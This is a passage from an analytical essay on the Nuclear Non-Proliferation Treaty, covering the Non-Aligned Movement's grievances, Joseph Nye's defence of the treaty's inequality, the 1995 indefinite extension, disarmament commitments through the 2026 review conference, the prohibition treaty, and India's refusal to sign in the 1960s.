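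The Non-Aligned Movement also objects to export controls. Its *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (2019) argues that nothing in the treaty forbids the transfer of peaceful technology just because it is "sensitive". Sensitive technology means chiefly uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel, which can both yield material for bombs. Exporters restrict it anyway, through groups with limited membership. The Movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), made to the committee on peaceful uses, called these groups "non inclusive" and warned against new benchmarks for small modular reactors that could disadvantage developing countries. The General Assembly has shown some sympathy. Its Resolution 76/234 asked for states' views on undue restrictions on exports to developing countries, according to a report by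 the United Nations (2022).

Article IV promised the fullest possible exchange of technology, and the Movement says exporters have withheld it. The Movement also objects to a new inequality between suppliers and customers, a division that the treaty does not contain. It asks for open membership of the control groups and no restrictions on states that already accept full-scope safeguards.

The Zangger Committee, a group of exporting states that interprets the treaty's rule on supplies, answers that controls prevent diversion and make all states safer. The treaty's wording supports both sides. It contains no exception for sensitive technology, but its provision for the "fullest possible" exchange does not oblige any government to sell a particular plant to a particular buyer. Exporters have had motives besides safety. In a 1987 interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, held by the American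 Archive of Public Broadcasting, the former American official Joseph Nye recalled that the United States had hoped its early nuclear exports would give it leverage over the recipients.

The Movement's last complaint is that nuclear-weapon states are lenient towards outsiders and allies. It says that some of them have helped states outside the treaty obtain material and know-how for weapons. Most of its members see the 2008 waiver for India as an example of this favouritism. At the 2010 review conference, the first after the waiver, the Non-Aligned Movement (2010) asked the parties to reaffirm that they must implement the treaty "in a non-discriminatory manner". An outsider that can buy reactors without accepting full-scope safeguards gets better terms than a member, although the treaty was supposed to favour members.

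The Non-Aligned Movement also applied the charge to allies in its *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) to the committee on safeguards. It said that nuclear-weapon states that share weapons with other states violate Article I, and that the states that take part violate Article II. NATO governments deny this, because the United States keeps control of the bombs it stations in Europe.

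This complaint is also about a broken promise, and its remedy is to apply the existing rules to everyone. But the Movement overstates some of those rules. It refers to a "total and complete prohibition, as stipulated in the Treaty", on nuclear transfers to states outside the treaty whose facilities are not under safeguards. Article III.2 requires safeguards only on exported material and material produced with exported equipment. Exporters' policies and a political decision by the parties in 1995 later made full-scope safeguards a condition of new supplies. Trade with a state outside the treaty can therefore break a commitment to the members without breaking the treaty.

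### Why the Movement speaks with one voice and acts with several

In *Nuclear Politics and the Non-Aligned Movement* (2012), William Potter and Gaukhar Mukhatzhanova explain much of the gap between the Movement's language and its members' conduct. They describe a coalition that outsiders often mistake for a bloc, which works by consensus and reuses agreed language from one meeting to the next. A fairly small group of governments with an active interest in nuclear diplomacy do much to shape its positions. Many of the others have few diplomats to spare for the subject and little reason to contest the text. The book's subtitle, *Principles vs. Pragmatism*, refers to the tension between the Movement's shared ideals and its members' national interests.

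Members of the Movement have also recently submitted papers on their own or with states outside it. Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* includes four from Iran alone, on disarmament, peaceful uses, the Middle East and security assurances, though the Movement submitted its own papers on all these subjects. Belarus and South Africa co-signed the Zangger Committee's paper on export procedures. Chile, Nigeria, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates joined Germany, Japan and other American allies in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026).

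Some members have moved further from the common position. The Movement defends every state's right to the full nuclear fuel cycle, but the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its territory in a 2009 agreement with the United States. The Movement condemns nuclear weapons sharing, yet Belarus has said since 2023 that it hosts Russian weapons. *The Gas Lights Are On and the Match is Lit* (Acheson, 2026) reports that at the 2026 conference the United Arab Emirates backed an American objection to Iran holding an office there.

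Because of these divisions, the joint papers are a poor guide to what any one member would do, but they show which grievances no member was willing to oppose. The Movement's 2026 statements contain no threat to withdraw. Most members intend to stay in the treaty and criticise it to improve its terms.

### Nye's argument for accepting inequality

"NPT: The Logic of Inequality", published in *Foreign Policy* in 1985 by the American political scientist Joseph Nye, is the best-known defence of the two classes. Nye had run much of American non-proliferation policy in the late 1970s, and he warned readers in an earlier article, *Maintaining a nonproliferation regime* (1981), that this role might affect his objectivity.

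His argument begins with the ordinary meaning of sovereign equality, which is that states have the same legal standing. Nobody infers from this that they must have equal armies, so a critic who thinks nuclear weapons should be treated differently has to give a reason.

The rest of Nye's argument depends on his empirical claim that if many more states had nuclear weapons, the risk of their use would rise for everyone, including states that had none. New arsenals could be small and vulnerable, which would tempt their owners to fire first in a crisis. Some owners would have untested command systems, or face coups or wars with their neighbours.

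Kenneth Waltz, another American political scientist, argued the opposite in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He expected new nuclear powers to become cautious because they would know that a war could destroy them. If Waltz is right, equal possession is fairer and safer, and Nye's defence fails. The historical record is too short to settle the matter. Small arsenals have not yet led to nuclear war, but a policy that works for nine nuclear-armed states may not work for thirty, and a single failure could kill millions. After Russia invaded Ukraine, which had given up the Soviet warheads on its soil, Nye (2022) still argued that in the long run all countries would gain more from a strong non-proliferation regime than from arsenals of their own.

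Abolishing nuclear weapons would also make states equal. Nye did not think it safe in the near term, because if states disarmed while they still distrusted each other, a government that had hidden a few bombs could dominate the rest. He treated abolition as a distant goal that depended on political change.

If universal possession and rapid abolition are both more dangerous than a small number of nuclear powers, a state that cares more about survival than rank has a reason to accept an unequal rule. The reasoning resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle that an inequality can be just if the worst-off do better under it than they would under equality. The argument does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to deserve their position, since even an arbitrary cutoff date can be useful if the alternative is no cutoff.

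Nye's defence depends on how the nuclear powers behave. In *Nuclear Ethics* (1986), he sets out five maxims for them. They may hold nuclear weapons only for self-defence, must never treat them as normal weapons and must minimise harm to innocent people. They must also reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term and their reliance on nuclear weapons over time. The last maxim makes the inequality provisional, which is similar to the Movement's view, although Nye gives no date for ending it.

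So Nye and the Movement disagree less about principle than about whether the five have met the conditions, and about who decides. The evidence from 2026 mostly counts against the five. Hanson (2026) lists the lapse of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, along with renewed threats of nuclear testing and the American and Israeli attack on Iran. In that attack, a nuclear-weapon state and a state outside the treaty struck a treaty member. Defenders of the five can point to the large cuts in nuclear arsenals after the Cold War and to the absence of any nuclear attack since 1945.

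Even if the five have failed, Nye's premises do not give others a right to build weapons. A new arsenal would still endanger its neighbours, who are not to blame for the conduct of the five. Such a failure would give non-nuclear states a stronger claim to reform and a good reason to refuse further burdens.

### Order, fairness and the limits of Nye's argument

Hedley Bull, an Australian theorist of international relations, would have agreed with Nye that order may require inequality. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), he argued that great powers help keep order by managing their relations with one another and using their dominance over weaker states. But he warned that they cannot make their special position fully explicit, because states that are formally their equals would resent it too much. He added that they must avoid causing conspicuous disorder themselves and meet some demands for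 just change.

Bull's warning exposes a gap in Nye's case, because Nye's reasons for wanting few nuclear powers do not show that a treaty should name two classes. An unwritten understanding in 1968 might have avoided some of the lasting resentment the treaty caused. But it would have been much weaker, since inspectors need a written rule to enforce and governments need one to judge whether their neighbours are complying.

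Nina Tannenwald, an American scholar known for her work on the taboo against using nuclear weapons, argues in "Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime" (2013) that fairness is a practical requirement, because states' willingness to support the regime depends partly on whether they see it as fair, both in how it distributes burdens and in how its members make decisions. Nye's argument mostly concerns fairness in distribution, since it compares the dangers that different distributions of weapons would produce. It is a weaker reply to a government that benefits from restraint but has no say in an exporters' club whose rules it must follow.

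Harald Müller, a German political scientist who served on his country's delegations to review conferences, also regarded justice as a real motive in nuclear diplomacy. In "Between Power and Justice" (2010), he traced much of the regime's trouble to unfulfilled promises and double standards. *Norm Dynamics in Multilateral Arms Control* (2013), which he edited with Carmen Wunderlich, examines how conflicts over justice change the rules. These conflicts are hard to settle by compromise because the parties have different ideas of fairness. One government thinks fairness requires equal rights, another that everyone should keep the promises already made, and a third that rule-breakers should not profit.

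States' conduct partly supports Tannenwald and Müller's view that unfairness makes states reluctant to take on new duties. Egypt has refused the Additional Protocol and linked its refusal to Israel's absence from the treaty. But Indonesia and South Africa, which also sharply criticise the five nuclear-weapon states, accepted the protocol around the turn of the century. A sense of injustice is therefore not enough by itself to make a state refuse, and it seems to matter most where a government also has a security reason to do so, as Egypt does.

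### One treaty seen by two states

The first case is a country with one research reactor, no plans for a bomb and a nuclear-armed neighbour. Mongolia is close to this case but has two such neighbours, Russia and China. Under Article II, the country promises not to acquire weapons it was not seeking, and inspectors have little to visit. In return, other states in its region that might have built weapons promise not to, and inspectors check them. Each arsenal they don't build is one less threat that the country could neither match nor escape.

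The treaty does nothing about the neighbour that is already armed, but that neighbour would be armed without the treaty too. The unequal rule is clearly better for such a state than the likely alternative, though disappointing compared with a world without nuclear weapons. The state can therefore support the treaty and still complain about the lack of disarmament and binding security assurances, but it has no use for an equal right to build a bomb.

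A country with power reactors, trained engineers and a hostile neighbour might be able to build a weapon in three years. Under the same articles, it gives up a possible deterrent, as well as bargaining power with its allies and perhaps prestige at home. Because it has a large nuclear industry, it also faces more extensive inspections, and export controls affect more of its plans.

The security a country gains by giving up nuclear weapons depends on its neighbour. If the neighbour is also a non-nuclear-weapon state, each gives up the weapon on condition that the other does, and both may be safer. If the neighbour is one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states or a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty, the treaty restrains only one side of the rivalry. The country then has to find security elsewhere, usually from an ally, and a non-aligned state by definition has no such ally.

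A state gains from the treaty when its neighbours' restraint, together with any protection and technology it receives, is worth more to it than the option of building nuclear weapons. Article II forbids both countries to build them, but only the second could do so. The first therefore gives up almost nothing and gains from even modest restraint by others, while the second gives up a great deal and may lose more than it gains.

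A poor state with no nuclear plans can easily promise not to build nuclear weapons. But its industry may grow, its alliances may end and its government may change, so the promise could be a burden in thirty years. The state therefore has a practical reason to care whether its lower rank under the treaty is permanent.

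## The 1995 decision to make the treaty permanent and the disarmament record since

Article X.2 allowed the 1995 conference to keep the treaty in force indefinitely, extend it for one fixed period and then let it end, or extend it for a series of fixed periods. The parties made it permanent, and with that decision the nuclear-weapon states made promises on disarmament that they have mostly not kept.

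### The deadline as leverage

Michal Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* cites a finding that about half of all international security treaties have a limited term, which averages five years. Governments want a limit when they cannot tell how an agreement will work out for them, as was the case for West Germany and Italy in the 1960s. By 1995 both countries had changed their minds. The United States had given them conventional arms and nuclear protection, and nuclear weapons had lost much of their appeal, particularly in Germany.

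The Non-Aligned Movement took over the argument for a limited term, but for a different purpose. Few of its members wished to leave the treaty, but many wanted the nuclear-weapon states to have to ask for another term. Venezuela suggested an extension of only five years, and Indonesia proposed successive periods of 25. Jean du Preez, a former South African diplomat, explains the two versions of this rolling extension in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (2026). Each new period would either need a majority vote (a "red light") or begin automatically unless a majority stopped it (a "green light").

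Either version would have given the weaker states a power they had nowhere else in the treaty. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states could veto an amendment or block a critical review document, but together they had only five of about 175 votes on extension.

The threat behind this power was hard to use, though. If the treaty lapsed, Indonesia would also lose its neighbours' promises not to build nuclear weapons. The United States had also maintained since 1989 that the treaty would stay in force if the conference failed to decide. A deadlock might therefore have hurt the supporters of permanence less than their opponents hoped.

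### How the majority formed

Before the 1995 decision, permanent extension did not look certain. *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti, 2020), a record of a meeting of former delegates and historians, reports that barely half the parties attended a preparatory session in September 1994. Article X.2 required a majority of all parties, so an absent state in effect counted against every option.

The United States and its allies therefore set out to raise attendance. European governments pressed other countries to join the treaty and send delegates. The parties moved the conference from Geneva to New York, where more small states keep permanent missions, at the suggestion of the United States. Several Pacific island states joined in time to take part, and the US Department of Energy paid for Palau's representative to fly in.

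Western diplomats were so absorbed in lobbying that they arrived at the 1995 conference with nothing to offer their opponents. According to Onderco and Nuti, the diplomats had spent the preceding months on voting procedure and on ways to split the Non-Aligned Movement. The parties had still not agreed whether the ballot would be open or secret. South Africa made the offer that allowed a settlement.

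South Africa had joined the treaty in 1991, after dismantling a small nuclear arsenal, but joined the Movement only in 1994. Du Preez then handled the treaty at its foreign ministry. In February 1995 he and a senior colleague, Peter Goosen, recommended extending the treaty for successive periods of perhaps 15 years, each requiring a vote in favour. At the start of April they briefed the deputy president, Thabo Mbeki. The foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, preferred a limited extension, and Nzo's adviser wanted a single fixed period, in line with the Movement. Mbeki disagreed with all of them. He thought the treaty too important to put at risk and compared freedom from nuclear annihilation to a basic human right. South Africa would support indefinite extension without conditions and propose a set of disarmament principles to go with it. Goosen and du Preez drafted the principles overnight.

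President Clinton and Colin Powell, the recently retired head of the American armed forces, had written to Nelson Mandela in February to ask for his support. Du Preez says that the letters did not directly influence South Africa's position, and that officials he later asked in both countries knew of no American pressure on Mbeki. But he is defending his own delegation's work, and a new government that needed foreign investment could work out for itself what Washington wanted. South Africa also had its own reason to support the treaty, since it had given up its nuclear weapons and was counting on the treaty to keep other countries from building theirs.

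The Movement's ministers met at Bandung in Indonesia to agree on a common position, probably to extend the treaty by rolling periods of 25 years. Onderco and Nuti place this meeting in the conference's second week, but du Preez remembers it as months earlier. In both accounts, the ministers failed to agree. Other members criticised South Africa, but it would not give way, and the Movement works by consensus. Its members, more than half the treaty's parties, were now free to decide for themselves, and American and allied diplomats could approach them one at a time.

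Nzo had announced South Africa's position on 19 April, the second day of national statements. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, asked to use the South African proposal as the basis for his consultations. About 25 delegations then negotiated the accompanying texts in private, and most governments had no part in the drafting.

Meanwhile, Canada collected signatures for a resolution to extend the treaty indefinitely. It obtained 103 or 104, depending on the account, when about 90 were enough. Du Preez doubts that all the signatories would have voted for it. Canada did not publish its list, and some delegates told him privately that they had signed without instructions from home. Two campaign groups surveyed the delegations' speeches and found between 63 and 73 delegations in favour of unconditional indefinite extension, and about 92 undecided or in favour of something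 else. But the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reported that observers who counted pledges just before the conference had already found a bare majority for indefinite extension.

Dhanapala avoided a vote. The decision of 11 May noted that a majority supported indefinite extension, and the conference adopted it without voting. This suited nearly everyone, because supporters avoided a narrow result, which South Africa had warned would weaken the treaty, and opponents avoided a public defeat. As a result, there is no record of how many governments would have chosen permanence, and the absence of a vote is poor evidence that they all consented to it.

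Onderco argues that even a superpower could not have secured the treaty's permanent extension through coercion or persuasion alone. The United States worked through a network of other governments, such as Canada, which could reach delegations that Washington could not easily win over. Onderco also finds two rival explanations insufficient. American power cannot fully explain the outcome, since the United States could never have coerced every opponent. The value that states placed on the treaty explains why they did not let it end, but not why they made it permanent.

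The United States still applied pressure. Clinton sent firm messages to Mexico and Egypt, and American officials reminded Mexico of the aid that had just rescued its economy. In 1968 a non-aligned government that annoyed the United States could turn to the Soviet Union, but by 1995 Russia was on the American side and there was no other superpower to turn to. Onderco's network explains well how the supporters built their majority, and the lack of a rival patron probably explains why so few governments held out afterwards.

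### The promises that came with permanence

The conference adopted three other texts alongside the extension. One strengthened the review process by adding preparatory meetings and giving them more substantive work. Another, the Principles and Objectives for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament, grew out of the South African draft. It called for a treaty banning nuclear tests, negotiations to end the production of fissile material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals. The third was a resolution on the Middle East that Arab states had demanded.

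The nuclear-weapon states made sure that the extension did not depend on these promises, so it would stand even if they broke them. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*, many non-aligned governments had feared that indefinite extension would let the nuclear-armed states keep their arsenals for ever and escape accountability for eliminating them. Dhanapala tried to reassure them in his closing speech by denying that permanence meant "the permanence of nuclear apartheid".

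For a few years the arrangement seemed to work. In 1998 a group of middle-sized states, including South Africa, Brazil, Egypt, Ireland and Mexico, formed the New Agenda Coalition to press for disarmament. At the 2000 review conference it negotiated the thirteen practical steps with the nuclear-weapon states in private, with a Norwegian diplomat as moderator. The steps included the "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals, a test ban, an end to fissile material production for weapons, and further American and Russian cuts. The 2010 conference agreed on 64 actions, of which 22 concerned disarmament. These set 2014 as the date for the five nuclear-weapon states to report on their progress, without setting a deadline for any reduction.

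| Commitment | Made in | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty banning all nuclear tests | 1995, 2000, 2010 | Open for signature since 1996, but not in force |
| A treaty ending production of fissile material for weapons | 1995, 2000, 2010 | Negotiations have not begun |
| Preserving the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences | 2000 | The United States left it in 2002 |
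| Eliminating the five arsenals | 2000, repeated in 2010 | No timetable and no negotiations |
| Regular reports by the nuclear-weapon states | 2000, 2010 | Some reports, but no agreement on how to discuss them |

The test ban is the most successful item on this list. None of the five has openly carried out a nuclear explosion since 1996, though the United States alleges that China conducted a small test in 2020, which China denies. A worldwide network of monitoring stations is already operating. But the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. Tariq Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, writes that delegates at the 2026 review conference referred to reports that Washington was considering whether to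 stop funding the monitoring organisation and resume explosive testing.

A test ban also restricts the nuclear-weapon states less than it does a newcomer. By the mid-1990s the five had data from decades of explosions and could maintain tested designs without further tests, whereas a newcomer would have difficulty developing its first advanced weapons without testing. The test ban was the promise the five came closest to keeping, and it also protected their lead.

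Du Preez doubts that a shorter extension would have secured more. Under the Movement's 25-year plan, the parties would have had to agree on a new term at the conference held in 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and he thinks they might have failed. The danger was real, but he may overstate it. Review conferences fail because they need consensus, while the red-light plan needed only a majority, so no single government could have blocked renewal. A large group of dissatisfied states could still have withheld it, and the prospect of that vote, which the non-nuclear-weapon states gave up in 1995, might have made the five more careful about their promises in the years before.

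### Fewer warheads, and the treaties that limited them

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at roughly 70,000 in 1986. At the end of November 2026 the president of the UN General Assembly, Khalilur Rahman, put it at more than 12,000 and expected it to grow, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). This fall of more than 80 per cent is the best evidence the nuclear-weapon states have that they took Article VI seriously. Russia and the United States hold most of the remaining warheads.

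The timing weakens this claim, because a large part of the fall came before the 1995 conference, as the Cold War ended. The formal limits came from agreements between Washington and Moscow. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules, and New START, signed in 2010, allowed 1,550 deployed ones. These agreements limited deployed weapons and the missiles and bombers that carry them, but did not require either government to dismantle the warheads it removed. Much of the reduction in total warheads therefore came from national decisions that no treaty required, such as the withdrawal of thousands of short-range weapons after 1991.

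The NPT may still have helped. Both treaties refer to Article VI in their preambles, and an American president who wanted cuts could use it as an argument at home. But it is hard to find a reduction that a review conference brought about by itself. If the NPT had been the main cause of the reductions, it would probably also have held back the other nuclear-weapon states in recent years. Instead, China is expanding its arsenal, Britain has raised its warhead ceiling, and du Preez notes that France announced plans in March 2026 to enlarge its arsenal.

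New START expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, and Russia and the United States had not negotiated a successor. The expiry left their nuclear arsenals without agreed limits for the first time since 1972 and ended the treaty's provisions for on-site inspections and data exchanges.

Neither side has entirely ruled out further arms control. Russia has offered to respect the old limits for another year, and both Russia and China have urged the United States to consider the offer. The United States wants talks that include China, but China replies that the states with the largest arsenals must make cuts first. Kimball thinks that negotiations among five states with such different forces could become an excuse for doing nothing, and suggests that all five first freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers.

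### The review conferences of 2022 and 2026

The stronger review process was supposed to hold the nuclear-weapon states to account, but any party could still block an agreed document. The 2015 review conference ended without one, and Russia blocked the 2022 draft, which expressed concern that Ukraine's authorities had lost control of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Russia would not accept references to its occupation of the plant, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an observer's account of the final day of the 2026 conference, Hassan Elbahtimy (2026) says that the quarrels of 2015 and 2022 hid a wider disappointment with weak drafts.

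The 2026 conference opened in New York on 27 April. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft unusually early, then cut it from thirteen pages to eight to try to reach agreement. By the last day, the main dispute was over one passage in paragraph 15: "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." The United States insisted on keeping it. Iran refused to be singled out and objected that a passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites had been removed.

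Viet could have put the draft to the conference and forced one of the two governments to object in public. He chose not to, apparently at China's suggestion. He said afterwards that no single state had blocked consensus, which was formally correct. Consensus required both governments to accept the text, and at least one had rejected it. Viet said that other passages were also unresolved.

The disarmament section of the last draft shows what a successful conference would have produced. It still mentioned Article VI, affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and called on the nuclear-weapon states to hold a "constructive dialogue" on the basis of mutual respect and each other's security interests, which it said "could facilitate future arms control discussions". The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute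 Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) points out that the draft did not ask them to negotiate on disarmament, although the treaty has required this since 1970.

Earlier versions had gone further, mentioning a successor to New START, criticising the expansion of arsenals and discussing promises not to use nuclear weapons first. In the last version, the parties no longer reaffirmed the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010 but only recalled them. They would have discussed the five nuclear-weapon states' national reports only in the next review cycle, and in a "private plenary", which Elbahtimy thinks meant without civil society or international organisations. Flatoff and Kimball, who reported from the conference, write that the five states worked together to remove specific commitments. This cooperation is notable because they agreed on little else in May 2026.

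Most of the parties support the test ban, and they kept a call for the nuclear-weapon states to ratify it and continue their moratoriums on testing, despite American opposition. Rauf complains that a line recognising a norm against testing disappeared, but that loss is smaller than it sounds if the call remained.

The American delegate said in his closing remarks that his government had been ready to accept the last draft, according to a United Nations summary. This suggests that the draft would have required little of a nuclear-weapon state. Rauf quotes a blunter American remark from the same session: "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty." Canada, an American ally, asked the nuclear-weapon states to "honour their word". Malaysia thought those states were trying to make their indefinite possession of nuclear weapons seem normal.

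Observers disagree about how much a missing document matters. Some argued before the conference that the treaty can do without one, because inspections and legal obligations continue either way. Elbahtimy rejects this as a comforting excuse. He thinks a treaty depends on its parties' continuing acceptance of it, which three failures in a row put in doubt. For non-proliferation in the short term, the first view is more persuasive, since no government left the treaty after the failures of 2015 and 2022. But Elbahtimy is right to worry about disarmament, because the review conferences have been the main place where the non-nuclear-weapon states can press for it since 1995. The next one is not until 2031, 21 years after a conference last agreed on a substantive document.

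### A treaty with one rule

Many of these states had already sought disarmament through another treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which they negotiated in 2017 and which the five could not veto. The General Assembly had called for the negotiations, and 122 states voted for the text on 7 July. Its rules are the same for every member, so a nuclear-armed state must either disarm before joining or join and then destroy its weapons under a plan with a deadline.

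By November 2026 the prohibition treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories. Rauf's higher figure of 99 parties appears to include states that had only signed. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and none of the five nuclear-weapon states has attended a meeting of the parties, even as an observer. America's NATO allies have stayed out because the treaty forbids members from encouraging or helping anyone to possess nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with relying on American ones.

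Critics usually object that a ban removes no weapons if the states that have them do not join. Supporters accept that it will not remove any soon, and their argument does not depend on quick results. They compare the ban with the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, which made those weapons harder to justify and finance even in some countries that never joined. The comparison is not very strong, because no major power relied on landmines for its survival.

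France makes a different objection, that the ban treaty weakens deterrence and endangers Europe. Public pressure from a ban would fall mostly on democracies, while Russia could ignore it. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, answered this kind of argument in Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026), saying that instability and failing arms control made eliminating nuclear weapons more urgent. This is a fair reply to governments that cite tension as a reason for delay, but it leaves open how European governments would deter Russia in the meantime.

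The nuclear-weapon states also call the prohibition treaty incompatible with the NPT. Its members reply that it complements the NPT, a position they repeated at their 2026 conference, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. The members have the better legal case, because a state can obey both treaties at once. The prohibition treaty forbids everything that the NPT forbids to non-nuclear-weapon states, and under Article VI of the NPT, all parties are meant to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The two treaties could still compete politically if governments came to see the prohibition treaty as a replacement and neglected the NPT's inspections, but there is little sign of this so far. Members of the prohibition treaty must keep the safeguards they already have, though critics regret that it does not make the Additional Protocol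 compulsory.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons sets the same rules for all its members, but nearly all of them had already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT, so they took on few new burdens. The same rules would require Russia or the United States to give up the weapons at the centre of its defence policy. The five nuclear-weapon states joined the NPT because it required much less of them.

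The prohibition treaty's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, chaired by South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo and scheduled to run until 4 December. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the remaining governments to ratify the treaty, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Delegates began work on a plan for the next five years. The treaty also requires aid for victims of nuclear use and testing and the clean-up of contaminated land, and its members can do this work without the nuclear-armed states. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested its weapons, is promoting an international trust fund for this purpose with the Pacific state of Kiribati, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan reaffirms nuclear disarmament commitment at first TPNW review conference*.

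## India and Pakistan: refusal, sanctions and the 1998 tests

India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it had campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons long before the treaty existed. In April 1954, a month after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for an end to nuclear testing. On 10 October 1964, India asked the UN General Assembly to add an item entitled "Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons" to its agenda. *NPT@50*, an archival study from IDSA, a research institute funded by India's defence ministry, points out that India made this request six days before China tested its first bomb.

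India's diplomats used "non-proliferation" more broadly than the superpowers did, to include limits on the growth of existing arsenals. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN still distinguishes it from "non-dissemination", which covers only the spread of weapons to new countries. In March 1967 the foreign minister, M. C. Chagla, assured parliament that his government favoured an early agreement and would judge any draft by the principles of Resolution 2028, which required a balance of obligations (Parliament of India, 1967). Fifteen months later India abstained in the General Assembly's vote on the treaty, and it has never signed.

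### China's bomb and the search for a guarantee

China had defeated India in a border war in 1962, so its nuclear test in 1964 gave India a hostile nuclear-armed neighbour. India already had a research reactor from Canada and a new plant near Bombay for separating plutonium. Homi Bhabha, who ran the nuclear programme, claimed that his scientists could explode a device within eighteen months. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri refused to build a bomb but allowed preliminary work on an underground explosion.

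The alternative was to rely on another country's nuclear weapons for protection. West Germany and Japan did so through their alliances, but India wanted protection without joining one. In April 1967 L. K. Jha, secretary to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, went to Moscow, Washington, London and Paris to ask for a guarantee. He wanted at least the United States and the Soviet Union to promise to act as soon as a nuclear threat developed. If an attack came, he wanted them to respond at once under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which permits collective self-defence, and report to the Security Council afterwards. The promise was to hold whatever the merits of the dispute.

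Neither superpower would go that far. In *Nuclear Security*, Jha (1967) told his government that the Americans wanted to avoid anything that needed new Senate approval, and so preferred a declaration within their existing duties under the UN Charter. The Soviet draft said that the nuclear powers "will have to act immediately", but did not promise that the Soviet Union would do so. Its second version also mentioned the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Jha doubted that Moscow would stay helpful if India refused to sign.

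Jha also thought that if China attacked India in the near future, both superpowers would respond strongly with or without a guarantee. But he believed that a promise to help any country, at any time and in any circumstances, would have to be much weaker. Even a categorical legal promise might fail, because "some excuse can always be found to delay action". Resolution 255, which the Security Council adopted in 1968, was a general assurance of the kind he had expected.

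During the same trip, according to Frontline, Vikram Sarabhai, Bhabha's successor, told the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that the treaty was "not saleable" in India. He hoped that nobody would take this for a secret wish to build a bomb. *The Making of a 'Ship-to-Mouth' Nuclear Power* (2014), a history of American policy in these years, argues that the Johnson administration did too little to prevent an Indian decision to build the bomb. The administration gave South Asia a low priority and assumed that India would eventually go nuclear anyway.

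### Trivedi's case in Geneva

V. C. Trivedi, India's ambassador to the disarmament talks, argued publicly against the draft treaty on 28 September 1967. In a speech recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967), he said that new nuclear powers appear because the existing ones keep building weapons. British and French delegates had warned in the 1950s that other countries would make nuclear weapons unless the existing nuclear powers stopped production. Britain still built more, and France and China tested weapons in 1960 and 1964 respectively.

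The draft's response to this problem was a ban on new arsenals and, in the preamble, a hope of disarmament. Trivedi denied that there could be any balance "between a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other". He proposed that every party, nuclear or not, should promise to make no more nuclear weapons. He also wanted inspections to apply equally to all parties and to concentrate on the enrichment and reprocessing plants that produce material for bombs. India would agree to wider inspections if the nuclear powers wanted them and accepted the same for themselves.

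India was demanding less than the language about discrimination suggests. The nuclear powers would have kept the weapons they had, and Trivedi conceded that his treaty would only freeze the threat at its existing level. He also acknowledged that these powers were not ready to write a disarmament programme into the treaty, and asked for an article stating their resolve to disarm. India was willing to accept unequal possession for a time, as long as the same rule on future production applied to all states.

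Earlier in 1967 Trivedi had told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that stopping production had nothing to do with a quid pro quo: "Nobody wants any compensation." He differed here from the governments that wanted disarmament in return for their restraint. A government that wants something in return may settle for part of it. Trivedi thought a treaty that let arsenals grow failed at non-proliferation itself, so promises of technology or future talks could not fix it.

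His demand for a right to peaceful nuclear explosions was harder to defend. Engineers then hoped to use such explosions to dig harbours or release gas, and the superpowers offered to carry them out for other countries for a fee. Indian delegates called this arrangement "atomic apartheid". But a device that could move a hillside could also destroy a city, so a state free to develop one would have most of what it needed for a bomb.

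Trivedi's remedy also did not address India's main danger, China's nuclear arsenal. He himself noted that China opposed signing any non-proliferation treaty, so the treaty would not have limited that arsenal even if the superpowers had accepted every Indian amendment.

### The private reasons for refusing

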